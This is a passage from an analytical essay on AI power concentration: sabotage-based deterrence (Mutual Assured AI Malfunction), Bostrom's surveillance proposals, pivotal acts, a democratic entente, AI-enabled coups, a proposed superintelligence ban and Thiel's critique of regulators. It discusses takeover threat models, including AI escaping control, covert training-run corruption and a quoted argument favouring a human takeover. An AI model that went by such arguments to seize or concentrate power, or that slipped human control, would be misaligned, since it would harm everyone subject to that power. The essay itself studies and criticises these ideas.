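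These objections weaken any confident claim that China will never race, but they do much less to show that it is racing now. Chinese companies' desire for superintelligence does not prove that their government is trying to rule the world, just as American companies' desire for it does not prove this of the American government. A secret Chinese programme could be alleged whatever the public evidence showed, and it would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres and a large part of China's limited supply of advanced chips. The public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's position, and the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to justify an American bid for dominance by pointing to a Chinese one.

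### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, other states would probably stop it before it succeeded. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang later moved to Meta.

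A rival has reason to stop a state's bid for AGI whether it expects the state to control the machine or lose control of it, because both outcomes are intolerable to the rival. A state in control may be able to dominate it, and a loss of control may kill everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors list ways to stop the bid, from least to most severe: spying, quietly corrupting a training run, attacking power stations or cooling systems with malicious software, and bombing the data centres. They argue that a state that expects this response should not make the bid. They criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project because it would invite the same response, and satellites could easily see the huge data centres it would need.

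Katzke and Futerman had already warned that a rival might attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds the hope that the threat of attack could keep the peace. It proposes that states agree on what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to avoid false alarms. It also calls for controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and for ordinary economic and military competition. Each leading state could seek economic leadership and even military superiority while preventing the other from reaching dominance.

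Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it would know if one had happened. With AGI, a rival has to act before the system it fears exists, without knowing how close that system is to completion. It may attack too early or too late, and bombing another nuclear power's territory could start the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

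Whether the rival should sabotage an American project depends heavily on how sure it is of its target. Suppose it thinks that the project, if left alone, has a 40% chance of ending in American dominance or in a machine nobody controls, and it considers either outcome as bad as a major war. If sabotage would stop the project half the time, it would reduce this risk by 20 percentage points, so the rival should attack if it thinks the chance of causing a war is below 20%. But if it is only 25% sure that the data centre belongs to such a project and not to an ordinary business, sabotage reduces the risk by only 5 points, and the rival should hold back if the chance of war is above 5%.

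The same data centre could produce both commercial products and a superintelligence, and this uncertainty protects whoever is making the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a clearer signal: AI that carries out AI research with hardly any human involvement. But OpenAI already has the goal of building an automated AI researcher. If rivals adopted that signal as their tripwire, an American company would be planning to cross it as part of its ordinary business strategy. The rivals would then have to strike at something every leading laboratory is attempting, or their threat would lose credibility.

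Sabotage may also delay an AI project only briefly. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, and engineers who have completed a training run once can repeat it. A six-month delay helps the rival only if the rival uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

The threat of sabotage may also not be mutual. A state with much better hackers and defences could sabotage everyone else's projects while protecting its own, and so gain the monopoly that deterrence was supposed to prevent. The strategy keeps power divided only if the leading states remain about equally able to hurt one another, and a large lead in AI might end that equality before anyone noticed.

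Even so, the argument is a serious problem for an official who wants to control AGI, because rivals might try sabotage even if it would not always work. The more convincingly he tells his own legislature what control of AGI would bring, the more reason he gives those rivals to interfere.

### How the claims grow abroad

In 2017, China's State Council justified its plan partly by noting that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security. Within months, Americans were citing the Chinese plan in the same way. That November, Schmidt told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The State Council's own target for 2030 was to become a major centre of innovation, so Schmidt was already describing a goal of leadership as dominance, though only of industries. By 2024,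 Helberg was describing a Chinese race to AGI, and in the Action Plan, Trump cites the race America's competitors are running as the reason American dominance is a matter of national security.

Cautious officials tend to assume that a foreign government wants more than it has admitted, because overestimating a rival's ambition wastes some money, while underestimating it might lose the country its independence. They answer with a stronger claim of their own, which officials on the other side read just as cautiously. Each government can sincerely regard its own language as defensive and quote the other's as proof.

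The American change of vocabulary makes misreading more likely. An American official who writes that the country intends to win the race for super intelligence may be thinking of exports, electricity and a competition for schoolchildren. A Chinese official reading this may have seen the warning in *Qiushi* that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and has to consider whether the American means "super intelligence" literally.

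## The case for a well-governed singleton

American and Chinese officials have said far more about who should lead in AI than about how the winner should govern. Some philosophers and AI researchers have taken up the question of how to govern. They think the world needs some unified control, at least for a while, and that people could design it well enough to make it safe. Bostrom gave an early version of this argument when he listed the advantages of a good singleton. Later versions include more detail about what the control would be for.

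### When anyone could destroy a city

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if one could have been made with only a battery, a metal object and some glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, since others would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Some people would then have blown up cities out of nihilism, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

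Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and nothing reliably settles the gravest disputes between states. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The EA Forum entry on the hypothesis traces an early form of it to a 1945 speech by Bertrand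 Russell in the House of Lords.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people today, so even if police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. But a single state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, could endanger everybody else, and some weapons might tempt states themselves to strike first. Bostrom thinks the world would also need strong global governance to handle these cases.

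The power he has in mind would suppress only what a very large majority strongly opposes, and settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation. But he adds that, for the purposes of this argument, it would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. People who want to control AGI could quote that in their own support.

Bostrom himself raises the obvious objection that such a system would be an excellent tool for tyranny. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and repeats his earlier worry about a world government that goes bad. Waiting to build the system until the danger it is meant to prevent is obvious would avoid this risk for now, but he doubts that waiting would be safe. The system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Even after decades in fear of nuclear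 war, the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of tyranny with "structured transparency", under which the system works only if several independent parties give permission. Requiring more parties to agree makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the system more likely to miss real emergencies. Suppose five bodies must agree, and each would approve an abuse 10% of the time. If they decide independently, all five would approve only one attempted abuse in 100,000. But if each also fails to respond in time to 5% of real emergencies, the system will miss about 23% of them, and Bostrom needs it to miss almost none.

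Bostrom also replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is a mild form of the defensive argument and has its usual weakness, which is that anyone who wants to build the system can call their own project the careful one.

Even if the system worked, it might not be worth the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a black ball that the system would neutralise, and building the system adds five percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. The system is then worth building only if permanent tyranny is less than four times as bad as the devastation it prevents. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of humanity as devastation. The survivors could rebuild, whereas the subjects of a permanent tyranny could never free themselves, so many people would consider the tyranny much more than four times as bad. The case for the system is much stronger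 if the black ball would kill everyone. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

Heavy surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalises many of those who come to want civilisation destroyed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but if repression made such people ten times as common, the police in the example above would lose eighty cities instead of eight. Ćirković would add two milder measures to Bostrom's: mapping in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, and reducing the influence of totalitarian movements. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that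 technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### The long reflection

Bostrom's argument covers survival but not what humanity should do once it is safe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of ruin is low and stays low. It would then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best before committing to one. Ord and MacAskill call this period of deliberation the long reflection.

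The proposal doesn't require anyone to know the right values in advance, so it avoids the greatest weakness in the would-be controller's case, his confidence in his own moral views. But in *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill described a difficulty he called the lock-in paradox. A society that wants to keep its moral options open has to stop anyone from closing them by, for instance, conquering the others or claiming distant stars before the debate ends. The rules that prevent this must last as long as the debate does, so humanity may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Liberal societies face a similar paradox when they refuse to tolerate movements that would abolish tolerance.

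One can answer that a rule about how to decide is different from a decision. A constitution that protects free speech and free movement leaves people able to change their minds about almost everything else. This is a good answer, but such rules are not neutral. They favour ideas that spread by argument over those that survive by keeping outsiders away, so a closed religious community might reasonably say that the rules had biased the reflection against it from the start.

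It is harder to say who would hold power in the meantime. Somebody would need the power to stop an irreversible project anywhere on Earth, which requires a singleton or an agreement among states that is nearly as strong. Whoever held that power would always have an excuse to keep it, since they could say that humanity needed more time to think. If they had a 2% chance in each century of deciding to keep power for themselves, a 10,000-year reflection would have only about a 13% chance of ending as planned.

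Spreading the task among several states would help, because each could watch the others. They could agree to postpone a few irreversible steps, such as claiming other star systems, for a fixed number of years and then vote on whether to renew the ban. This would be much less than the full long reflection, and it would require much less power. MacAskill thinks the full version is unlikely to happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

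### The pivotal act

Fear of misaligned AI led researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a more drastic proposal. If any developer's misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a careful team cannot make the world safe just by aligning its own system, because a careless team may finish a few months later. The careful team would therefore have to use its AI for what the researchers call a pivotal act, a single action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The team would not have to govern anyone afterwards, so supporters of the proposal can sincerely say they have no wish to rule the world.

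In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that the arguments for this plan are flawed and that the plan harms any institution that adopts it. An organisation that intends to shut down all its competitors by force, even without violence, gives them reason to distrust it, hurry, and refuse to cooperate on safety. Competitors can't easily tell whether a team will stop after one act or keep its monopoly, and the team's own members may not know either. Critch was glad that successful AI laboratories did not seem to hold this philosophy. The single project Hassabis hoped for would have avoided the problem only if nobody else had started one.

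In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch instead proposes that many people and institutions change humanity's course through many separate acts. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. The slowdown Amodei asked for in September 2026 and the international organisation Altman and Pachocki proposed would both be processes of this kind.

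Defenders of the pivotal act reply that such a process may not exist. According to one argument in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, AGI destroys the world by default, and humanity will not get smoothly from 2022 to a good future unless somebody takes a major deliberate action. Heroic interventions seldom work, but that is no guide to the rare situation that needs one. A commenter on Critch's second post suggests that the real disagreement is over whether any workable plan could also be politically acceptable.

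The reply is partly fair, but the pivotal act makes sense only in a narrow range of cases. One team must have aligned a superintelligence, which it needs to carry out the act, while the others are about to fail and no government can make them wait. If alignment were easy enough for all the leading teams, nobody would need to stop them. The team would have to be sure of its situation while relying on an AI whose loyalty it had never tested on anything so important.

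### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's proposal puts governments in charge. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracy's apparent victory at the fall of the Soviet Union would be made to last. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes this as perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

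Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, calling the entente a delusion. He wrote that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". His objection applies whatever one thinks of democracy, because a coalition that cannot control its AI gains nothing by building it first. He reported that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He later described a camp within AI safety who think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore want their own group to build it.

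In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, said more about who might seize power with AI. He ranked the candidates by how much they worry him:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI, whose leaders might turn it on their own people.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which they could seize from the companies that own them.
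4. AI companies, which might for example use their products to brainwash their customers.

Amodei admits that the last entry is awkward for the head of an AI company. He notes that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so they would have to break the law to build most of the tools of an autocracy. A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the industry, "almost by accident".

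He warns that a handful of officials in a democracy might be able to run an army of drones by themselves. He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and treat autonomous weapons with great caution.

Amodei also argues against relying on a balance of power. Several autocracies with powerful AI could be unable to conquer one another, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each repressed its own population indefinitely. He is right that a multipolar world can be thoroughly unfree. But he also raises the possibility that AI will make autocracy unacceptable as a form of government anywhere. A coalition that acted on that belief and succeeded would lock in one set of political values for the world, even though those values may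 well be the right ones and democracy lets people revise a great deal.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, makes the coalition sound less like a hegemon. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. They would also work together on the danger of losing control of AI. This partly answers Tegmark, but they could work on the problem and still not solve it.

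Whether the members could still resist one another depends on who makes the chips and trains the models. If most of that capacity were American, the other members might be formally sovereign but unable to refuse the United States anything important. Amodei himself compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and some of the coalition's members could be that far behind.

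*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that great-power competition becomes suicidally reckless if AI is as dangerous as its makers say. It also objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to the American president's conduct abroad. Amodei would presumably reply that he already ranks democracies second on his list of dangers. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology* asked how anyone knows that adversaries would refuse a slowdown if a group of countries seriously bargained for one. Nobody knows, and the entente would be much easier to justify if such an offer had already been made and failed.

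### Trustees and owners

Supporters of all four proposals have in mind a trustee, who holds power for other people's benefit on terms those people can enforce, rather than an owner, who sets his own terms. But they leave much of the arrangement unspecified.

| Proposal | Who would hold power | Who could opt out | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against black balls | A global authority, or one dominant superpower | No state, where the danger is grave enough | When a defence exists, which may be never |
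| Long reflection | Unsettled | Probably nobody who could act irreversibly | When humanity has made up its mind |
| Pivotal act | The first team with an aligned AI | No rival developer | After one act, if the effect lasts |
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments | Any country, at the cost of chips and protection | No date |

Consent has to come from the people the power would bind, most of whom live outside the leading country or company. Bostrom's narrow mandate has a fairly strong claim to that consent, because almost everyone already wants to prevent the things it would prohibit. Amodei's coalition has a weaker claim. He wants to make staying outside it less and less attractive, and a government that joins because it can no longer defend itself has agreed under duress, much as Russell wanted Stalin to.

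The governed also need a way to remove the people in charge, and a legal right to do so may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. An AI army would make the problem worse, since it would not desert a leader who had lost his office. Amodei suggests that a court or legal panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and that developers could train the weapons to obey legitimate oversight. He also thinks AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". For companies, he offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the firm to its mission, as one check among others that the industry should develop. Such a body would be an effective check if it could overrule the chief executive even when he, his staff and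 his investors all disagreed with it.

A right of exit conflicts with the purpose of the control. If any state could leave an agreement against a weapon that kills billions, the agreement would protect nobody. A trustee could still limit the prohibition to that weapon and let people leave for countries with other laws, religions and economies. Someone who claims to be preventing a catastrophe and also forbids emigration is asking for more power than that purpose requires.

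An end date works best if power lapses unless the governed renew it, so the holder has to make the case for it again. For about three centuries, Roman dictators served at most six months. Then in 82 BC Sulla, backed by an army loyal to him, took the office without a time limit, and Caesar later became dictator for life. An end date would restrain the controller of an AGI only if someone else could still enforce it when it arrived.

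For that, outsiders must be able to check what the AI will do, whom it obeys and how much computing power its holder has. It is much easier to check how many chips someone has than whom an AI obeys, so a promise to share control is hard to verify even when the person making it is sincere. Outsiders can at least see whether that person accepts binding limits while they can still insist on them. By Altman's account, Musk would not accept such limits in 2017.

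## Warnings about lost pluralism and whether they advertise what they warn against

People who warn about unchecked control of AI disagree about who would gain that control. Some scholars and politicians fear a laboratory or a state that has AGI. The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, fears a regulator who would stop others from building it. Both sides want to preserve pluralism, the lasting coexistence of different values and centres of power. But each also describes a position of power that an ambitious reader might want.

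### Fear of a laboratory or a state

In *The Precipice*, Ord treats a permanent bad regime as a catastrophe comparable to extinction, because either would destroy most of what humanity could have become. He sorts such regimes by who wants them. Sometimes nobody does, but people can't coordinate to escape. Sometimes a small group wants the regime and forces it on everyone else. Sometimes almost everyone wants it, because they share a mistaken ideal. Only the second kind requires a would-be controller, so stopping every such person would still leave the other two possible.

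Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, focus on the risk of a small group seizing power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to obey, and advanced AI could replace them. The three researchers think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try to seize power this way, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy. They recommend audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, strong security and government oversight.

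They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they think leaders may not consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity, so early safeguards could prevent the temptation. Davidson does not think anyone at the leading AI companies is explicitly planning a coup today, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, counts only a few dozen people working on the problem. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million. AI companies give a version of the same warning about themselves. OpenAI's Charter promises not to "unduly concentrate power", and Amodei includes AI companies in his list of those who might seize power.

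In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the warning to Congress with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says he wants the public, not a few "Big Tech oligarchs", to decide humanity's future.

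The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Violators could face twenty years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI. The second is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Both definitions depend on what the machine can do, regardless of who gives it orders, so the ban would apply to a machine that obeyed a founder perfectly as well as to one that obeyed nobody.

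The bill would be less reassuring to someone who fears a state with AGI. The ban applies to any "person or entity", and the summary doesn't mention the government's own projects. The new agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so its officials would need close access to both. The president would choose the agency's head, as he chooses the rest of his cabinet.

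### Fear of the regulator

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, also fears unchecked power, but he expects it to come from people who promise safety. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who rises before the end of the world. Thiel uses the word for a person or a system that seeks a single world state. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

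The argument does not depend on the theology. Thiel had explained it in October 2024 in an interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II*. He discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which a charismatic man takes over the world, though neither gives a convincing reason why everybody submits. Thiel thinks the reason is fear. Since 1945, people have been able to imagine weapons that could end the world, and they might accept a world government if they were frightened enough. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he said, such a government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere. People could not leave it and no one outside could check it, which he compared to "East Germany with no escape".

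The villain of one of the novels is a socialist senator from Vermont, and Thiel said this had made him a little nervous about Sanders. Two years later, Sanders proposed a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Thiel is unfair to Bostrom, who raised the danger of a bad world government himself and left open whether global policing would be worth the risk. History also counts against Thiel's theory. The fear of atomic war was fresh in 1946, when a film presented the choice as "one world or none", but the Baruch Plan still failed and no world government followed. Fear of AI might prove more persuasive than fear of the bomb did.

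His point about enforcement is better. As long as the most powerful AI needs enormous data centres, inspectors can enforce a ban by watching a small number of buildings. If developers later learn to build a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, inspectors will have to watch far more people, and a modest treaty could grow into something like the surveillance state Thiel describes. Supporters of a ban would need to say how much surveillance they would accept before letting the ban fail.

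Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a fuller version of the argument in July 2026 in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. They portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses talk of existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this describes exactly the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That convenience is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Lichtenberg's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody can discuss any particular regulation in good faith if regulators serve the Antichrist. Even a narrow, well-designed safety rule would count as evidence of the plot, since Thiel expects the Antichrist to promise "peace and safety".

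Thiel's reasoning also applies to more people than he names. He cites Lord Acton's maxim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which applies as much to a company with a superintelligence as to a world government. He does include his own country, calling it "ground zero of the one-world state" as well as of the resistance to it. But the three legionnaires he named are two scholars of AI risk and a climate campaigner, none of whom is building AI.

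Each remedy gives power to somebody whom another critic fears.

| Source of the warning | Who might take control | Proposed protection | Who would gain power from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-enabled coups* | Leaders of AI projects, heads of state, military officials | Audits, openness, security and oversight | Auditors and government overseers |
| Sanders and Casar | AI "oligarchs", or AI itself | A ban, a pause and a federal agency | The agency and the president |
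| Thiel | A world authority that promises safety | Independent nations and continued invention | Companies and countries already ahead |

80,000 Hours concedes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### Looking for a convert

The ideal evidence that such writing spreads the ambition it warns about would be a reader who had shown no interest in controlling AI, read a warning, cited it, and then tried to take control. Several people fit part of that description.

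Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, a month after it came out, and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sixteen months later he helped found OpenAI, and in 2017 he asked for initial control of its proposed company. But his fear of AI and his wish to intervene both predate the book. Mallaby told Mounk that Musk's public terror of AI goes back to 2012, when Musk first met Hassabis. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that if Musk couldn't be the one to build AI, "he wanted nobody to do so".

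The timing fits Altman better. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Three months later he proposed the project that became OpenAI. He seems to have concluded from the warnings that AI was coming and would matter enormously. He wanted someone other than Google to build it first, but that doesn't amount to wanting to rule.

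Altman later gave the most direct testimony that warnings had sped up AGI development. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". By his account, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this to a man who wanted his company to stop, and a tweet is not a careful account, but he was in a position to know why he had started OpenAI. His claim is about the ambition to build AGI, which is much more common than the ambition to control the world with it.

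DeepMind's scientific founders, who had met at a lecture on safety, had been part of the same conversations. Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others believed in the idea. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", meaning the people who expected machines to transform everything, but that he shared their assumption about a singleton. This is the clearest sign that a singleton appealed to a founder, though he had in mind a single careful project and not a world order.

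Leopold Aschenbrenner comes closest to turning a warning about lock-in into an argument for seeking dominance. Fear of a permanent dictatorship is his main reason in *Situational Awareness* for wanting the United States to reach superintelligence first, so the idea of lock-in clearly shaped his argument. He almost certainly knew the literature on it, because he had worked at the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that MacAskill advised. It is much less clear whether he influenced what the government did, since officials had been talking about Chinese ambitions since 2017.

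Nearly everyone in the field has read Bostrom, so the fact that a founder has read him is by itself very weak evidence that his book shaped the founder's ambitions. Suppose 90% of the founders whom the book did not influence had read it anyway. If we initially saw a 20% chance that it had shaped a particular founder's ambitions, learning that he had read it should raise our estimate to only about 22%.

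The evidence better supports an indirect effect. In April 2016, in a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that no one company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." So fear of concentrated power helped create a new competitor, and the following year its founders were arguing over which of them would control it. Fear of someone else's singleton was enough to cause this, even if the founders didn't find a singleton attractive themselves.

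### Profit, curiosity and the bomb

Other motives, most obviously profit, could have produced much the same behaviour. A company that expects AGI to do most of the world's work has good reason to build it first and keep competitors out, even if no one there has heard of lock-in. Profit explains the leading laboratories' spending and secrecy very well, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI's founders argued in private about an "AGI dictatorship".

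Curiosity is another motive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, once told Bostrom that political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. According to Mallaby's account, which *Book review* also quotes, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton accepted the warning about tyranny and continued for a reason unrelated to power.

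Governments had their own tradition of ideas about world domination to draw on. In 1919 the geographer Halford Mackinder wrote that whoever ruled the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa would command the world, and naval strategists had made similar claims about the sea. Putin's remark that the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world" makes the same kind of claim, and has no known connection to Bostrom or MacAskill.

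The rest of the singleton's appeal came from the atomic bomb. In 1945, more than fifty years before Bostrom used the word "singleton", Russell proposed turning a temporary American lead into a lasting world authority. Altman, Hassabis and the congressional commission all later compared their plans to the Manhattan Project. Even if nobody had written about superintelligence, a president whose advisers told him that a machine could win any war would probably have wanted to get it first.

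Mackinder and Russell gave private companies no reason to imagine themselves at the top of the world order, because both assumed that only a state could get there. The literature on superintelligence gave founders that reason by describing how a small group might gain a decisive lead and how its values might then last. If the warnings did spread an ambition, they are therefore more likely to have influenced founders than governments. The evidence shows that founders borrowed the ideas, but it does not show that the ideas made them want power.

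O'Sullivan complains of a different effect, that technology's "prophets" benefit from their own warnings because the warnings make them seem indispensable. A founder could gain authority this way even if no reader became more ambitious.

### How a warning becomes a race

A warning can also help start a contest among people who don't want one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, consider the risks of talking about AI as a race alongside the risks of racing. These risks include developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledge that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. This makes the effect of the talk hard to measure. When a government increases its spending after a speech about a race, the speech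 may have caused the increase, or both may be responses to the same foreign plan.

In *Making the Best of the Most Important Century* (2021), Karnofsky offers an explanation of why such talk spreads. He contrasts a "caution" frame, in which everyone shares an interest in avoiding disaster, with a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who is in charge when powerful AI arrives. He thinks both concerns are legitimate but expects people to overrate competition, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal mistake, people are too confident that they know who the good guys are, and speeding up one's own side tends to be lucrative.

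If Karnofsky is right, warnings about lost pluralism are more likely to backfire than warnings that AI will escape everyone's control. A runaway machine threatens all sides equally, but when the threat is a dictator with an obedient machine, readers soon start to imagine who the dictator would be. Sanders combines the two fears when he attacks oligarchs for building machines they can't control. His version is a poor advertisement because the oligarchs don't get to rule in it either.

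The LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* shows how readers can find reasons to favor a coup in a warning against one. One reader suggested, without endorsing the idea, that leaders who believed in the danger might put their own allies in charge of the laboratories so that any coup would be a friendly one, and might also race China faster. Another challenged the claim that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI. He argued that if the human takeover also prevented the AI one, it might be "the best thing that could happen to humanity".

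His arithmetic is correct given his assumptions. If AI would otherwise take over with a probability of 30%, a human takeover certain to prevent this would reduce the expected loss from 30% of the future's value to 10%. But another participant replied that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI with enormous power while most of the people who could have kept it in check opposed the coup. If the attempt itself gave AI more than about a 22% chance of taking over, the advantage would disappear. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die in the coup, and it assumes that human rule would lose only a tenth of the future's value, which people who seize power tend to believe about their own rule.

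Nobody in that discussion was planning to seize power, and most who replied wanted to spread it more widely. But the discussion started from a report against human takeover, and within a few comments it included an argument for one.

Researchers could measure part of this effect by giving one randomly chosen group a warning about a permanent AI dictatorship and another group a neutral account of the same technology, then asking both whether their country should race to build it. The answers would help predict public pressure on governments but provide very little information about would-be controllers. If one reader in 10,000 has both the ambition and the means, a sample of 2,000 people has about an 82% chance of containing none.

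### Stating the danger without selling the prize

80,000 Hours acknowledges that work on this subject may give power-seekers ideas or start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. Among other things, 80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". The milder phrase may calm a reader who would otherwise feel accused, but an ambitious reader will understand either one. It also hides the fact that a particular person might choose to seize power and that others could stop him, because power can concentrate without anyone intending it.

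It also suggests concentrating on work that is hard to misuse. A power-seeker can do much less with an audit or a transparency rule than with a detailed study of how someone might take over. This is the most useful of the proposals, but safeguards cost money and annoy powerful people, so a legislature will want to know what they are for. Writers could publish their general conclusions and share the details privately with the people who build the safeguards, but many of those people work for AI projects, governments and armed forces, whose leaders are the most likely to misuse the details.

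Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh look for ways of describing AI development that encourage collaboration instead of a race. Such descriptions work well where the parties share an interest, as they do in not losing control of the AI. They help less with a government that understands the shared danger but still wants to win the race.

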